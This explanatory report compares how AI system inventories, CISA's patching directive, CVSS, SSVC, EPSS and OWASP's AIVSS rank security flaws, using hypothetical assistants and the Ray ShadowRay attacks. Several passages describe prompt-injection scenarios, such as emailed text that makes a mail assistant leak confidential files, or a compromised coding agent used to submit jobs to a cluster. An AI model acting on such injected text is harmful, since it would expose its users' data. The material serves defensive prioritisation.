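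A bank's exposure rating for a model is different from the model's exposure to attack. A model that sets the terms of every mortgage may run on a closed network that outsiders cannot reach. The bank would correctly record high exposure, but a security team that copied the rating into its own system would wrongly conclude that attackers could easily reach the model. The team could just as easily make the reverse mistake with a public chatbot that affects no portfolio, taking its low exposure rating to mean that attackers could not easily reach it.

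The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover the help bot, mail assistant or coding agent. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that banks must still manage such tools under general risk management expectations, and that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI. A bank may include its assistants in the same inventory, but the guidance doesn't define a tier for them.

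Britain's banking supervisor uses a broader definition. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, covers quantitative methods whose inputs and outputs can be qualitative, which could include language models. The banks it covers must keep a complete and accurate model inventory, and a model's tier determines how rigorously they test and monitor it. The tiers depend on materiality and complexity, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) sets out a minor amendment made in April 2026, which did not change the tiers.

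Complexity in this sense raises the risk that a model is wrong and nobody notices. It could also matter for security, since a bank will struggle to test a system whose output it can't predict. But a simple model connected to a payment system could give an attacker far more power than a complex one that only produces a report.

### Risk classes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. It treats a system as high-risk when the system is a safety component in certain regulated products, or when its purpose falls in a listed area such as hiring, education, law enforcement or credit decisions. Even in a listed area, a system can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people.

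Other rules require transparency for systems that interact with people or generate content. Most remaining uses have no duties that depend on their class.

A system's risk class determines which legal duties apply, and high-risk status is a fair sign that wrong outputs could hurt people. Access to more data or tools doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. For example, if a company let its mail assistant open every document on the network but didn't change the assistant's purpose, the class would stay the same.

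### When the ratings disagree

The mail assistant shows how far these ratings can diverge. Nobody's rights depend on its drafts, but it can open confidential files. A model that scores people's loan applications, by contrast, reads figures from one internal database, runs on a closed network and produces only a score.

No single organisation would use all the ratings in this table, but each could reasonably apply to systems of these kinds.

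| Rating | Mail assistant | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| US high-impact status | No; possibly no entry of its own | Yes, if the score is a principal basis for the decision |
| US security category for confidentiality | High, if leaked files could cause severe harm | Moderate |
| US bank materiality | Outside the guidance | High |
| UK bank tier | Low, if the bank counts it as a model | High |
| EU AI Act class | Not high-risk | High-risk |

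Suppose researchers find a flaw in a software library that both systems contain. The flaw lets an attacker run commands by getting the library to open a specially made document. Strangers can email documents to the mail assistant, whereas the loan model never opens any. Fixing the mail assistant is much more urgent, but four of the five ratings put the loan model first. The confidentiality rating gives the right order only because the assistant's files are more sensitive. That rating would be the same even if strangers couldn't send the assistant documents.

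The majority would be right to put the loan model first if the flaw instead let a dishonest employee change the loan scores, because people might then wrongly lose access to credit.

Combining the ratings wouldn't solve this problem. If the organisation takes the highest rating for each system, both are rated high and neither ranks above the other. An average would mix harm from bad decisions with harm from leaked files, although a particular flaw may cause only one of them.

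### Missing and inaccurate entries

A well-chosen rating doesn't help if the inventory entry is wrong or missing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the first full round of federal inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20. Some lacked required facts such as the stage of development. Two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

The problems persisted as the inventories grew. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, GAO found at least one quality issue in 62 entries in the June 2025 inventory, which had 126 active uses. Many of the omissions, such as the missing statement of expected benefits in over a quarter of entries, would not affect a vulnerability score. But nearly 10% of entries didn't give the system's status or stage, which would affect a score because a security team couldn't tell from the record whether the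 system was running.

Some entries combined tools that a security team would want listed separately. One covered both a tool that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code, although the two operate independently and a flaw in the chatbot might not affect the translator. IRS officials disagreed with GAO that these needed separate entries, because staff use both in the same workflow. Grouping them is reasonable for describing how staff use AI, but a security team needs to know which software a flaw affects.

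Some entries were also added late. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a system to identify possible insider threats, but the system did not enter the inventory until June 2025. Eleven uses took a year or more to appear. Part of the delay is due to changes in federal guidance. Agencies were supposed to include all regression models, a basic statistical method, in 2023 but not in 2024.

Staff cuts made it harder to check inventory entries. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. A security team would probably agree, since it can phone the contact, but it may not have time if attackers are already using a flaw.

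The published inventory omits some AI uses that agencies record internally. In December 2024, the IRS listed 107 uses in its internal inventory and 49 in the public one. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. Outsiders can therefore judge only the form and the published answers, but an agency's own security team may have more information.

Information about safeguards is especially sparse. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required details, counting safeguards still in progress as missing. AI Analytics found no answer about ongoing monitoring, which should include security, for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses. That count overstates the failure to report, because OMB requires an answer only for fully deployed uses. A blank also doesn't prove that nobody monitors the system. Still, a team couldn't safely lower a flaw's score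 by assuming that a safeguard was in place.

### AI that nobody recorded

An agency can have AI that its staff don't know about. The IRS used a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometric methods. GAO found in 2025 that the inventory didn't include ID.me's AI, and officials responsible for the contract said they hadn't known the company was using any. If someone had disclosed a flaw in that AI before then, a search of the inventory would have missed it, even though taxpayers depended on the service.

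The inventory also omitted several contractor AI tools that the agency's criminal investigators used. Some officials hadn't realised that the reporting rules applied to contracted AI, and the investigators worried about revealing sensitive work. The investigators later planned to add seven uses, and the IRS began adding entries for ID.me.

Finding AI systems that are missing from an inventory is slow. An IRS procurement official told GAO that the agency had not yet examined thousands of contracting documents. Searching them for "AI" can miss systems, because a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology. A vendor can also add an AI feature to software that the customer bought years earlier.

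Some agencies had no public inventory to search. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small business programmes, found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had been using or developing AI before 2025. Officials couldn't explain why the agency hadn't published earlier inventories, and pointed to staff turnover and missing documents.

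Audits like these compare the inventory with contracts and interviews, so they are unlikely to catch an employee who pastes work documents into a personal chatbot account. An anonymous survey could estimate how many employees do this, but not how many deployments are missing from the inventory, since hundreds of people may use the same service. Most respondents also would not know which model version they used. The organisation would still have to find out which services its staff use and what data they have put into them before it could score a new flaw.

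### What is known about companies

Evidence about private inventories comes mostly from banks, because supervisors ask to see theirs. In October 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) met 21 firms to discuss AI and the PRA's rules on models (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In its slides, the PRA warned of inaccurate and missing information in model inventories and described banks whose ratings contradict their own policies (PRA, 2025). For example, a bank's policy might classify every AI model as at least medium complexity, while its inventory lists AI models as low.

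The consultancy Oliver Wyman heard similar things that month from heads of model risk at ten banks and building societies. It reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms classify, record, monitor and check their models (Oliver Wyman, 2025). Oliver Wyman advises banks on such problems. Neither it nor the supervisor says how many entries are wrong. These firms work under explicit inventory rules, and companies without such rules have less reason to keep complete records.

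The supervisor's slides also describe a problem with rating models separately. A bank may find that no single model is very important, even when it uses the same AI technique in several countries or portfolios and the models together deserve a higher rating. If the shared technique turns out to have a flaw, all the models may be vulnerable at the same time, and a team working from the individual ratings would put every one of them near the bottom of the queue.

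## How do general vulnerability rules use ratings already on file?

Security teams already have general rules for combining public facts about a flaw with records of their own systems. The newest is CISA's June directive, which gives federal agencies until 7 December 2026 to start meeting its repair deadlines. These rules apply to AI software as to any other software, and each uses different records from the organisation's files.

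### One question for the agency

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (*BOD 26-04*, 2026) sets each deadline based on the four facts listed earlier. CISA provides three of them for every CVE number, so an agency only has to work out whether its affected asset, such as a server, is publicly exposed.

The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for each. They fit into eight rows if the two answers about exposure are side by side:

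| In KEV catalog | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not exposed | Deadline if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
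| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage | 3 days, with forensic triage |

Forensic triage means checking whether someone has already broken in. "Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away.

Exposure changes the deadline in six of the eight rows. The GitLab flaw described earlier, for example, belongs in the second row. Under the new rules, an agency would have 14 days to fix a GitLab server that was open to the internet, but could leave one on a closed network until its next upgrade.

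The directive doesn't use the agency's impact ratings. Technical impact describes how much control an attacker gains over the vulnerable software, whatever that software is for. Taking over the help bot's web program counts as total control, and so does taking over a program that runs payments. If both programs are exposed, they get the same deadline.

Partial control also includes a low chance of gaining total control. This could matter for prompt injection, which often works on some attempts and fails on others. But a low success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an injection works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

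### What counts as exposed

An asset is publicly exposed if unauthenticated or untrusted people can access it over a public network such as the internet, wherever it is physically or logically located. In *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04*, chrisnaish (2026), an employee of the network-mapping company Forward Networks, writes that an agency must answer yes to whether an asset is exposed if any scan finds that it is. Agencies must also tag each externally reachable asset with its organisation, environment (such as production or testing), exposure and type.

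These tags can disagree with an exposure rating in an AI inventory. Suppose staff sign in to the mail assistant through a page on the open internet, and the company rated the assistant's exposure low because only staff can use it. Under CISA's definition, the assistant probably counts as exposed, because any stranger can connect to the sign-in page and attack a flaw in the code behind it. If staff had to join the company's network before they could open the page, the assistant would not count as exposed, even though email from strangers would still reach the model.

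According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the tagging rules cover assets that outsiders can reach at a routable IP address, meaning one that works across the internet. The tag therefore records network connections, which a scanner can find, but not the content that a system reads.

An agency also has to match these tags, which belong to machines and services, to the AI uses in its inventory. The name of the authorised system may connect the two, but one system can contain both a public web server and a closed database.

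### Deadlines that move

The deadline is counted from when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog or when the agency's monitoring finds it on an asset, whichever comes first. After that, taking a system off the internet can extend the deadline, and a KEV listing can shorten it.

Suppose the coding agent contains a library with a flaw that gives attackers total control and that they can exploit automatically. The agent's machine isn't exposed and the flaw isn't in the catalog, so the agency has 60 days to fix it. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalog, the agency has three days and must also check for a break-in, regardless of the machine's exposure tag.

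According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance recommends that after a listing like this, agencies decide within two hours whether the flaw calls for the fastest response. They should collect evidence and apply critical patches within 24 hours, and report on the triage within 72. An agency whose inventory names only the agent's vendor could spend the first two hours finding out whether the agent contains the library.

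CISA expects few flaws to need this treatment. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon's annual report on data breaches supports his doubts about speed. It found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days. CISA's figures cover only one agency's workload and don't show whether attackers exploit the postponed 60%.

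### The same rules for cloud services

FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, has brought its own rules forward by nearly six months to match, so providers must follow them from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) allows providers with a corrective plan a grace period until 7 March 2027, and will then revoke the certification of any service that doesn't comply. A vendor that hosts a mail assistant for federal agencies would have to follow these rules.

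FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in two ways. Unless providers have evidence otherwise, they must assume that attackers can automate an exploit. They must also evaluate whether each vulnerability is likely to be reachable over the internet, while CISA's directive requires checking only whether the asset is exposed. For example, an exposed server can have one flaw in its public web page and another in a maintenance program that accepts no outside connections. Both flaws get the same result under CISA's directive but can get different results under FedRAMP's rules.

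A provider can also mitigate a flaw, without fully repairing it, until attackers can no longer exploit it automatically or reach it from the internet. This is useful for AI systems, where the best available response may be to disconnect a tool or block a source of text.

### Adjusting a CVSS score

The directive doesn't use CVSS scores, but many organisations use them to decide what to repair first. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that whoever issues the base score assumes the worst case for where the software runs. Users can correct this assumption with the environmental metrics, which come in two kinds.

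Security requirements record how much confidentiality, integrity and availability on the affected system matter to the organisation, each rated low, medium or high. Ratings on file fit naturally here because a US agency can copy them almost directly from the system's security category, changing "moderate" to "medium".

Modified base metrics replace the public description of the attack with one that fits the organisation. If the public score assumes an attack from anywhere on the internet but the system accepts connections only from a local network, an analyst can change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent". These metrics depend on both the flaw and the deployment, so nobody can fill them all in beforehand.

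A flaw in a mail assistant might let an outsider's message extract confidential documents. In CVSS version 3.1, the metric values behind a score form a short string called a vector. For this flaw, the vector might record that the attack works over a network, is not complex, and needs no account or action by a user. The attack affects something beyond the vulnerable component, so the scope is changed. Its impact is high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability.

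Each answer has a numerical weight. High damage counts as 0.56, low damage as 0.22 and none as 0. The formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* first combine the three kinds of damage:

combined damage = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

When the scope is changed, the next formula converts this to an impact sub-score:

impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

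The ease of the attack has its own sub-score, using the weights for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

CVSS adds the two sub-scores and multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the scope is changed, which gives 9.293. It always rounds up to one decimal place, so the base score is 9.3.

A security requirement changes only the first step. A low confidentiality requirement halves the confidentiality weight and a high one multiplies it by 1.5. The environmental formula also caps the combined damage at 0.915 and adjusts the last term of the impact formula to 3.25 × (0.9731 × combined damage − 0.02)¹³, which makes little difference here. Everything else in this example stays the same:

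| Step | Base score | Low confidentiality requirement | High confidentiality requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality weight | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Combined damage | 0.6568 | 0.4384 | 0.8752 |
| Impact | 4.717 | 3.079 | 6.067 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Sum × 1.08 | 9.293 | 7.523 | 10.751 |
| Score, rounded up, maximum 10 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 10.0 |

So a single rating on file can lower this flaw from critical to high, or raise it to the top of the scale. A medium requirement leaves the score at 9.3, as does a blank field. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the organisation judged its documents to be of medium importance or never considered the question.

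### Requirements and modified metrics

A low confidentiality requirement means that a leak would do little harm, but there may still be something to leak. Suppose the help bot used the same vulnerable software. It reads only pages that the company has already published, so its confidentiality requirement is low and the score is 7.6. That score is still rated "high", even though the flaw can't reveal a secret there.

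The analyst should instead set the modified confidentiality damage to none, which lowers the score to 5.8. If the attacker also couldn't alter anything that mattered, the modified integrity damage would be none too, and the score would fall to 0. To justify these changes, the analyst must know what the bot can read and alter.

Exposure affects the score less than one might expect. If the mail assistant could be attacked only from the local network, changing the attack vector to "adjacent" would lower the score from the original 9.3 to 8.2. But a low exposure rating on file does not by itself justify that change. In this example the attack arrives by email from outside, so "network" is still correct.

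An error in a CVSS score can carry over into other scores. For example, AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, starts with a CVSS score and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities.

### What changed in version 4.0

CVSS 4.0 replaced the equations. It sorts vectors into 270 groups, which experts ranked by severity. It looks up the group's score, then adjusts it slightly for the particular vector, so an analyst can no longer trace a requirement's effect on the score through a short calculation like the one above.

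Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification also changes the defaults, assuming the highest severity for any threat or environmental metric left blank. Setting a confidentiality requirement to "high" therefore leaves the score unchanged, while "medium" or "low" can reduce it. An organisation using version 3.1 could raise the priority of its most sensitive systems by recording them, but under version 4.0 it has to record the less sensitive ones and lower their priority. An incomplete inventory then leaves too many flaws near the top of the queue, which is safer than leaving them near the bottom but less useful for setting priorities.

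Version 4.0 also drops "scope" and scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. The security requirements adjust only the score for damage to the vulnerable system. For a mail assistant, the sensitivity of the documents can therefore change the score through the confidentiality requirement only if the analyst treats the document store as part of the assistant. Careful analysts could disagree about whether it is, because an assistant often has access to data that other products store.

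User interaction now has three levels (none, passive and active) instead of two. Passive interaction covers ordinary use, such as an employee opening a page without knowing that it contains an attack. For someone asking an AI system to summarize the morning's mail, this level is more accurate than either option in version 3.1.

### A decision tree for deployers

CISA's table is a simple example of the SSVC method. SSVC also has a general tree for deployers, and it uses more of what an organisation knows about itself:

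| Question | Possible answers | Can an inventory supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public proof of concept, active | No; this comes from public data about the flaw |
| System exposure | Small, controlled, open | Often, if someone has recorded network access |
| Automatable | No, yes | No; this describes the attack |
| Human impact | Low, medium, high, very high | Partly |

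The answers lead to one of four actions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now. "Scheduled" means fixing the flaw during regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means fixing it sooner than that, and "immediate" means putting other work aside to fix it. The tree has 72 combinations of answers, compared with CISA's 16, so it allows finer distinctions.

The middle answer on exposure, "controlled", is useful for AI systems. It covers networked services with some restriction on access, and sits between "small" (a local program or a tightly controlled network) and "open" (a service that anyone on the internet can reach). A mail assistant behind a sign-in page could be "controlled", while CISA's yes-or-no question would group it with a public website.

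Human impact combines harm to people with harm to the organisation's essential work. Harm to people includes physical, financial and psychological harm. A continuity plan, which sets out what an organisation must keep running in an emergency, can provide much of the information needed to assess harm to essential work. High-impact status can help in assessing harm to people if wrong output would hurt them, but it isn't enough on its own, because a flaw that only takes a system offline may do much less harm than one that alters its output.

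The two parts can differ for the mail assistant. The company could work without it for a week, so losing it would barely affect essential work. But if the assistant can open medical records, a leak could cause patients serious distress or financial loss. If an inventory rates the assistant "low" because staff can manage without it, an analyst who relies on that rating would take the wrong branch for a flaw that leaks data.

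The tree also has no question about technical impact. The analyst has to consider what an attacker could do with this flaw when choosing the level of human impact. Copying a single impact rating from the file would skip that judgement.

### Ray and the controlled network

For some AI flaws, network exposure is enough to determine how serious the flaw is in a given deployment. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a group of computers called a cluster. The company Anyscale leads its development. In 2023, Ray's interface for submitting jobs ran the code it received without checking who had sent it.

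The CVE Program published this as CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023, and the National Vulnerability Database gave it a base score of 9.8. Ray's maintainers disputed the record, arguing that running submitted code was the software's purpose and that they had documented that it should run only inside a strictly controlled network. Anyone who could submit a job was supposed to have permission to run code.

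In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported in *ShadowRay* that attackers had been using the interface on clusters open to the internet since September 2023, before the CVE record appeared. They had compromised hundreds of clusters, stolen credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. Oligo argued that the dispute had made matters worse because many scanning tools did not report the flaw. In November 2025 it described a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and attack others. By then it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, not all of which had necessarily been compromised. Oligo sells tools for detecting such attacks.

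The maintainers were right that the flaw posed little danger to a cluster that only trusted people could reach. But thousands of users had not followed the instructions, which was dangerous because Ray by default runs code from anyone who can reach it. Ray has since gained optional authentication.

An organisation with several Ray clusters mainly needed to know which ones strangers could reach, and it could have found this in a current network exposure record. Version numbers were little help because the behaviour was deliberate and no release at the time removed it. Data sensitivity was not a good guide to urgency either, because an attacker could steal computing power from a cluster that held no secrets.

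The three methods give that fact very different weight. This comparison assumes that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, as the open interface suggests. Before a KEV listing, CISA's table would give an exposed cluster three days and a closed one 60. SSVC would also separate them, rating exposure "open" for the first and "small" for one on a tightly controlled network. In CVSS 3.1, changing the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent" would lower the score only from 9.8 to 8.8, so an organisation that fixed everything above 7 would treat the two clusters alike.

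A closed network offers protection only while everyone and everything on it can be trusted. If the coding agent from the earlier example could connect to the Ray cluster, an attacker who controlled the agent could use it to submit jobs, even though the cluster's exposure tag would still correctly be "no".

### Do scorers agree?

These methods work only if people give similar answers to the same questions. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of vulnerability. The users disagreed on some metrics, even for some of the most widespread weaknesses. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had already scored. Some of the inconsistency therefore came from individuals changing their own ratings, so a team can't eliminate it by always using the same analyst.

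The environmental metrics have had less testing. In *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* (2017), Allodi, Biagioni and colleagues had 29 master's students adjust scores for networks that had to meet the security standard for payment cards. The students found it significantly harder to apply the security requirements correctly when the network was divided into separate zones than when everything was connected. Experienced staff who know their own network might do better, but real networks are also larger than those in an experiment. Adjusting scores for AI systems may be similarly hard, because their connections to mailboxes, document stores and tools can be at least as complicated.

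Small disagreements between analysts can have large effects. In the mail assistant example, one analyst might decide that the attack needs no action by a user, since the outsider only has to send a message. Another might decide that it does, because an employee has to ask for a summary. Under version 3.1, the first answer gives a score of 9.3 and the second 8.2, so only the first analyst would call the flaw critical. A decision table gives analysts fewer answers to disagree about, but a single disagreement can change the result more. In CISA's table, changing only the answer on exposure can shorten the deadline from 60 days to three.

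Scoring systems also disagree with one another. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on 600 vulnerabilities from four months of Microsoft's security releases. The four were CVSS, SSVC, Microsoft's own exploitability index and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The systems often gave the same flaw very different priorities. Some of this is reasonable, since a severe flaw can be unlikely to attract attackers. The disagreement means that an organisation's choice of system can matter as much as how carefully it applies that system.

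### Do the scores find the flaws that attackers use?

Data on exploitation considerably improves the choice of which vulnerabilities to fix. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci used a method from medicine to compare exploited vulnerabilities with similar ones that attackers had not exploited. They found that fixing vulnerabilities because of a high CVSS score was no better than choosing at random. A public proof of concept was a better sign of danger, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was better still.

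The team behind EPSS made a similar comparison with scores from October 2023, using about 139,000 vulnerabilities and checking which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixes aimed at exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS estimate of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

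The EPSS rule needs about a twentieth of the work but misses more than a third of the exploited flaws, which an organisation with sensitive systems might not accept. The figures also depend on which attacks EPSS's data suppliers can detect. Sensors that monitor internet services for attacks are unlikely to detect malicious instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads.

EPSS gives a flaw the same estimate for every organisation. Neither comparison tested whether adding exposure tags or impact ratings would have identified the systems that attackers later compromised. The Ray attacks are good evidence that exposure matters for one kind of flaw, but they don't show how many other flaws exposure would rank correctly.

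None of these studies set out to test AI systems. Their results probably apply to flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as Ray's job interface, because attackers find and use those flaws much as they do in other products. There is less reason to expect the same accuracy for prompt injection, where scorers must also decide what counts as user interaction, where the vulnerable system ends, and how to rate an attack that works only some of the time.

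## What do scoring systems made for AI add?

General methods such as CVSS and SSVC don't account for what an AI system can do through its tools, how much it remembers, or whether a person approves its actions. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds these factors to a CVSS score. Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The team revised this version, a step towards version 1.0, after receiving more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5.

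AIVSS assumes that an agent's abilities increase the harm a flaw can do. In OWASP's example, a flaw that lets an attacker query a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the results and email them to a competitor.

### Ten capabilities

An assessor scores ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where little is at stake | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
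| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Takes only structured input | Plain language for questions and searches | Plain language drives plans and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
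| Opacity | Staff can trace every action | Logs are partial | Staff can't tell why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed setup | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

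As defined, the factors describe the deployment rather than the flaw, so an organisation could score them in advance and keep the total in its AI inventory.

Here is one way to score the three invented deployments:

| Factor | Help bot | Mail assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
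| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | **9** |

The help bot has no tools and takes no actions. It gets half a point for answering questions in plain language and another half point because its wording varies, though only within what the company's help pages cover. It gets the other two half points on the assumption that its logs are partial and that it remembers only the current conversation.

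The mail assistant can search and save drafts without approval but can't send anything, so it gets half a point each for autonomy and tools. It searches based on plain-language requests, the contents of mail and documents affect what it does next, and its choices vary widely. We also assume that its logs show which files it opened but not why, that it remembers each employee's preferences between sessions, and that it switches to the permissions of whoever is using it.

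The coding agent has powerful tools, and it writes and runs code. It gets only half a point for autonomy because it works on a development machine, not a live system. It reaches 9 only if it also keeps notes between tasks, can use any of a developer's stored credentials, leaves no record of why it ran a command, and passes its work to one testing agent. An agent with the same tools but only session memory, better logs, limited credentials and no testing agent would total 7.

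### From factors to a score

The formula is:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS base score, which must come from version 4.0, and F is the sum of the ten factors. 10 − B is the most that can be added to the base score, and F/10 is the fraction of that amount that the agent's capabilities can add.

T represents exploit maturity. It is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M represents mitigation. It is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. Assessors who lack better information use 0.97 for T and 1 for M.

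Suppose the word-pattern flaw from the earlier example has a base score of 5.0, someone has published a demonstration, and no safeguards are in place:

| Deployment | Calculation | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot | 5 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 5.97 | 6.0 | Medium |
| Mail assistant | 5 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 7.91 | 7.9 | High |
| Coding agent | 5 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 9.365 | 9.4 | Critical |

The public base score is the same for all three deployments, and the exposure ratings on file put them in the wrong order. AIVSS ranks the coding agent first and the help bot last, which matches what the attacker could do in each.

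The severity labels are less certain than the order. The milder coding agent, with a total of 7, would score 8.4, which is "high" instead of "critical". Each half point on a factor changes the score by about 0.24 here, so a few disagreements about logs or memory can move a system into another severity band.

### When the rating on file outweighs the flaw

With F at 9 and T at 0.97, the formula for an unmitigated flaw simplifies to:

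AIVSS = 8.73 + 0.127 × B

An extra point of CVSS severity therefore adds only about an eighth of a point to the final score. After rounding, every flaw with a base score of 1.8 or more is critical in the coding agent, although CVSS scores below 4 count as low severity. A flaw with a base score of 0, which means it does no damage, would still score 8.7.

The same comparison for all three deployments shows how the effect grows with F:

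| CVSS base score | Help bot (F = 2) | Mail assistant (F = 6) | Coding agent (F = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

A trivial flaw in the coding agent outranks a serious one in the help bot. That may be right if the trivial flaw lets an attacker steer the agent. But if it only lets someone crash the program, and a developer can restart it in a minute, the agent's memory, credentials and tools don't make the crash any worse but still raise the score to 9.0.

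OWASP's document includes one worked example for each of ten agent risks, and the scores show the same compression. The base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low. The AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high.

In reply to concerns about precision, OWASP says that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. It tells users never to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. This is sensible advice for interpreting scores, but it makes the compression worse. If all critical scores are equivalent, the team responsible for the coding agent has almost no way to decide which of the agent's flaws to fix first.

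The formula also adds and multiplies these ordinal values to assign each flaw to a severity band. Telling users to ignore the decimals doesn't solve this, because a small change in the arithmetic can move a flaw from high to critical.

Evidence of attacks also has little effect on the score. If attackers started using the word-pattern flaw, its score in the coding agent would rise from 9.4 to 9.5. CISA's table, by contrast, can shorten a deadline from 60 days to three when a flaw enters the KEV catalog. OWASP argues that the gap between a demonstration and an attack is negligible for agents, because many exploits are written in plain language and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working exploit. That is plausible for prompt injection, but it is a weaker reason to ignore evidence of attacks on ordinary software, where attackers still exploit only a small share of published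 flaws.

### A different formula in the previous version

OWASP's version 0.5 produced much lower scores. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, gives the older formula. That formula averages the CVSS score and the factor total, then multiplies the result by exploit maturity and mitigation.

With the same factor totals, a flaw with a base score of 5.0 gets these scores:

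| Deployment | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Help bot | 3.4 (low) | 6.0 (medium) |
| Mail assistant | 5.3 (medium) | 7.9 (high) |
| Coding agent | 6.8 (medium) | 9.4 (critical) |

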